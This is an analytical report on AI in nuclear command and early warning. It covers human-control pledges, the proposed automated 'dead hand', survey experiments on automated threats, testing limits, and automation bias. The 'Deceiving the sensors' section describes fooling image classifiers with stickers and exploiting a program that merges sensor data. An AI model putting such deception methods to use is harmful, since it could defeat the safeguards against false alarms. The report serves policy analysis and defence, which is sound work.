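Two projects would add machine learning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to distinguish missiles from other objects by their speed, shape and altitude, so that operators see fewer false tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and look for connections that analysts might miss.

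Agahi also describes researchers' suggestions for using software to compare the infrared signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or to look for odd readings that point to a broken sensor. The second idea addresses a real weakness, since equipment faults caused several Cold War false alarms. But NORAD fixed its 1980 fault with simple error checks, so not every such problem needs machine learning.

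| Task | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking launches | Semi-automated systems in service |
| Analysing data at Strategic Command | AI in use, details undisclosed |
| Protecting NC3 networks from hackers | Work under way |
| Removing false missile tracks | In development in 2024 |
| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | Plans announced in September 2026 |
| Matching infrared signals, spotting broken sensors | Suggestions by researchers |

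AI could also affect a nuclear decision from outside the NC3 network. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the uses that could change how leaders read an enemy's intentions. A president who has spent a week reading AI-assisted reports that an enemy is preparing to attack may be more willing to believe an alarm, even one from a satellite that uses no AI.

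### What the rules cover

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises cover different parts of the chain.

| Text | What people must control |
|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision |
| British and French policy | All actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
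| US and Chinese statement, 16 November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | The actions that carry out a president's decision on nuclear use |
| UN resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI |

The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi is the narrowest. A country could let AI produce every warning and recommendation that reaches its leader and still keep this promise, as long as the leader made the launch decision. The wording also doesn't clearly rule out an automatic system that a leader switches on in advance, because a government could claim that switching it on was the human decision.

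The American, British and French policies cover more because they include "informing" the decision. Satellite warnings and attack assessments inform a president's decision, so on an ordinary reading a person must help handle them. But the policies do not specify which actions are "critical" or what the person must be able to check.

During the false alarms of June 1980, there were people at every command post, so NORAD would have met the 2022 standard, which requires a person in the loop. But officers recognised the error largely because some of them had a separate feed from the sensors. The standard does not require that second source of evidence, and AI that merges all the data into one assessment could remove it.

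In the 2025 defence act, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for people to act before a launch. This policy protects the later steps toward a launch better than it protects the warning data at the start. The provision only states policy and does not ban spending on particular systems.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has the widest reach. In it, member states demanded "human control and oversight" over the whole command system and urged nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not binding and does not define control or oversight.

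Mexico proposed the resolution, and the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) lists the committee vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, but those figures are probably from the full Assembly vote in December. No nuclear power voted in favour, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States, Russia, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against.

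France therefore voted against a text that cited its own policy on human control. It may have objected because the text covered whole systems instead of "critical" actions, or because it asked governments to report on how they keep control. The American vote is also hard to interpret. The best-known American objection concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation complained this text could lead to "a global governance regime" for AI. The delegation probably had the same worry about the nuclear text. The vote does not show that Washington has abandoned its earlier position, because a government can oppose a broad resolution and still keep a narrower promise.

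Scharre and Depp call China's agreement in 2024 a "valuable first step". Russia has made no comparable pledge. A General Assembly resolution put the subject on the agenda of the 2026 session but did not commit the nuclear powers to negotiate.

### The case for an American "dead hand"

In the 2019 article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear deterrence, proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses approved in advance and direct the nuclear forces. It would be more automated than Perimeter, the Soviet system they named it after, in which a duty crew probably made the final decision.

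*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises the case for automation. Supporters argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike. Such a strike might destroy the command network before leaders could order retaliation, or rush them into a bad decision. Supporters also argue that an enemy would have less reason to strike if it knew that retaliation would follow regardless.

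The proposal combines two problems, slow response and undetected attack, that call for different solutions. A computer that waits for radar confirmation saves only a few minutes. It also cannot respond to a stealthy cruise missile that its sensors have missed, although such missiles are one of the reasons for the proposal.

If the worry is that the leaders might be killed, speed matters less, because a backup like Perimeter can wait for proof of an attack. Lowther and McGiffin make a good case that an enemy should not be able to prevent retaliation by destroying Washington. But that case supports command posts that can survive an attack and clear rules of succession at least as well as it supports automatic launch.

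Critics also cite automated systems that have failed elsewhere. A flight control system on Boeing's 737 MAX caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes, before people could step in. The market recovered, but nobody could reverse a missile launch. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about AI, see a substantial risk in removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

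### Would automation make threats more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz do not want any country to automate its launch decision, and they worry that one might do so to win a crisis. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they point out that Lowther and McGiffin's system would be defensive, whereas an aggressor could use a similar system to protect territory it had just seized.

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Political scientists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then has to swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make the threat believable in the same way. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom Schwartz and Horowitz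 quote, wrote that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

A threat can work even if it is not certain to be carried out. If a government considers a nuclear strike ten times as bad as giving in, it should give in once it puts the chance of a strike above 10 percent. Raising its estimate from 5 to 15 percent would change its decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early warning detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, participants learned that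 British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

The first two experiments showed each person only one version. The third had only 117 participants, all members of Parliament, so it showed each of them both versions in random order. The second and third experiments also used milder wording than the first, omitting the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision.

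| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
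| Effect on the perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

The results for members of Parliament matter most because politicians would have more influence over the response, but these results do not fit the theory well. Automation made the members less willing to defy Russia but did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that they thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

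The effect on the public was also limited. In the first experiment, strong opposition to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 percent, but overall support for defying him was still between 42 and 47 percent. The participants were also told that the automatic system was switched on, whereas in a real crisis NATO would have to work out whether Putin was bluffing, and would have good reason to suspect that he had kept a way to override the computer.

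These experiments are decent evidence that automation could make a threat somewhat more frightening, but weak evidence that it would win a crisis. The advantage comes from the perceived risk of an accident, since members of the public thought the automatic system was more likely to fire by mistake, which could be a reason to back down. But a mistaken launch would be a disaster for Russia too.

A leader might accept that risk for a short time. If an automatic system had a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake in a year, the chance over two weeks would be about 1 in 2,600. If two rival countries each left such a system on for ten years, the chance that at least one would fire by mistake would be about 18 percent. The two-week figure is probably too low, because a crisis brings more aircraft, missiles and alerts for the sensors to misread.

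### Almost no attacks to learn from

Machine learning needs examples, and nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. This is less of a problem for detecting missiles than for judging what a launch means. Countries test missiles often, so engineers have real recordings of launches, but none of a first strike or the political events that would come before one. Agahi similarly notes that AI may detect launches well but lack the context to tell whether they are a threat.

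The shortage of data also makes it hard to prove that a system is safe. If a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. In early 1980 NORAD's officers were evaluating events at a rate of more than 4,000 a year. To mistake fewer than one of these events per century for an attack, a program would need an error rate below 1 in 400,000. Showing this would take 1.2 million harmless events in a row without a mistake, or 300 years of data at 4,000 events a year.

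Simulations could supply a million events in much less time, but only the kinds of events their designers had thought of. The engineers who built BMEWS did not expect the moon to set off an alarm, and the designers of the Soviet satellites did not expect sunlit clouds to look like five missiles.

The same arithmetic applies to older software and to people, neither of which have been tested on a real attack. But engineers can usually trace an error in older software to a particular rule. Schwartz and Horowitz note that machine learning systems are more opaque, so it is harder to find out why one failed or whether a repair worked.

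### Deceiving the sensors

An enemy could also try to make the software fail. Schwartz and Horowitz describe two reasons for hacking an automated launch system. A country planning a first strike might want to stop the other side from retaliating, and a third party might want to start a war between its enemies.

An attacker may be able to fool an image recognition program without breaking into the computer that runs it. For the 2018 paper *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The program they tested misread the sign in 84.8 percent of the video frames filmed from a moving car, although a person would still have recognised it.

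That figure does not apply to missile warning, because the researchers could study the program they were trying to fool, while an enemy would have much less access to secret American software. The enemy would also have to deceive both infrared satellites and radars to get past the two-sensor rule. The rule gives less protection if one program merges both kinds of data before anyone sees them, because an enemy could then exploit the program's weaknesses instead of deceiving each sensor separately.

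### Trusting the machine too much

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person is willing to disagree with the computer. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily and to overlook problems it has not flagged.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured automation bias in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with or without advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew most. This fits the case of Stanislav Petrov, who doubted the Soviet computer in 1983 partly because he had worked on its software. Most participants were not military officers, though, and none faced a real deadline.

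This problem is especially hard in nuclear warning because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a radar system produced 50 false reports a year, as BMEWS once did, and new software correctly removed 45 of them. Officers would see it get nine cases out of ten right and would have good reason to trust it. But if the chance of a real attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, there would still be 5,000 false alarms for every real one. The software would make the officers' work easier without making any single alarm much more believable, and officers used to trusting it might not notice the difference.

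In a 2026 operation outside nuclear command, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report, written with the help of AI, had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons components. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. According to Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one source thought the incident "almost started a war".

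Keating considers this a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible but unproven, because CNN did not establish how the analyst used AI or how the mistake was discovered. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to question their sources, but she thought AI made it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. The incident is better evidence that a false report can pass through several people before anyone stops it, even when they have far longer than the few minutes available in a missile attack.

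Keating also cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas members, even though it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. If that is right, the soldiers had formal control but did little to catch the system's errors.

### Making human control checkable

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says the human-in-the-loop principle is necessary but not enough, because governments have not agreed on definitions or how to hold one another to it. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for security agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards".

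Countries could start with regular, independent fail-safe reviews, which examine whether their nuclear systems could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's article, Isabelle Williams calls for all nuclear powers to carry out such reviews with AI in mind. She argues that AI may undermine three assumptions that earlier reviews could make: that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement is central. She also points out that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officers do not understand advanced AI. A useful review would need both groups, and the AI specialists would need access to highly secret systems.

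Reviewers could measure automation bias during exercises by planting false AI assessments among correct ones and recording how often officers reject the false ones. If officers caught 59 false assessments in a row, reviewers could be 95 percent confident that officers would catch at least 95 percent of similar ones. The correct assessments are essential because officers who rejected everything would otherwise pass the test. Reviewers could also check whether officers can see each sensor's data separately, and whether anyone keeps a record of false reports, which NORAD did not do before June 1980.

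Proving any of this to another country would be much harder. A government can show inspectors a missile silo, but showing them its warning software would reveal how to deceive the software, and the government could change it after they left. The General Assembly asked only for published policies and voluntary information, "without prejudice to national security". Governments could still exchange descriptions of their procedures, such as whether officers must compare an AI assessment with the original sensor data before calling the president. Rivals could not fully verify such a description, but it would commit a government to something more specific than keeping a human in the loop.
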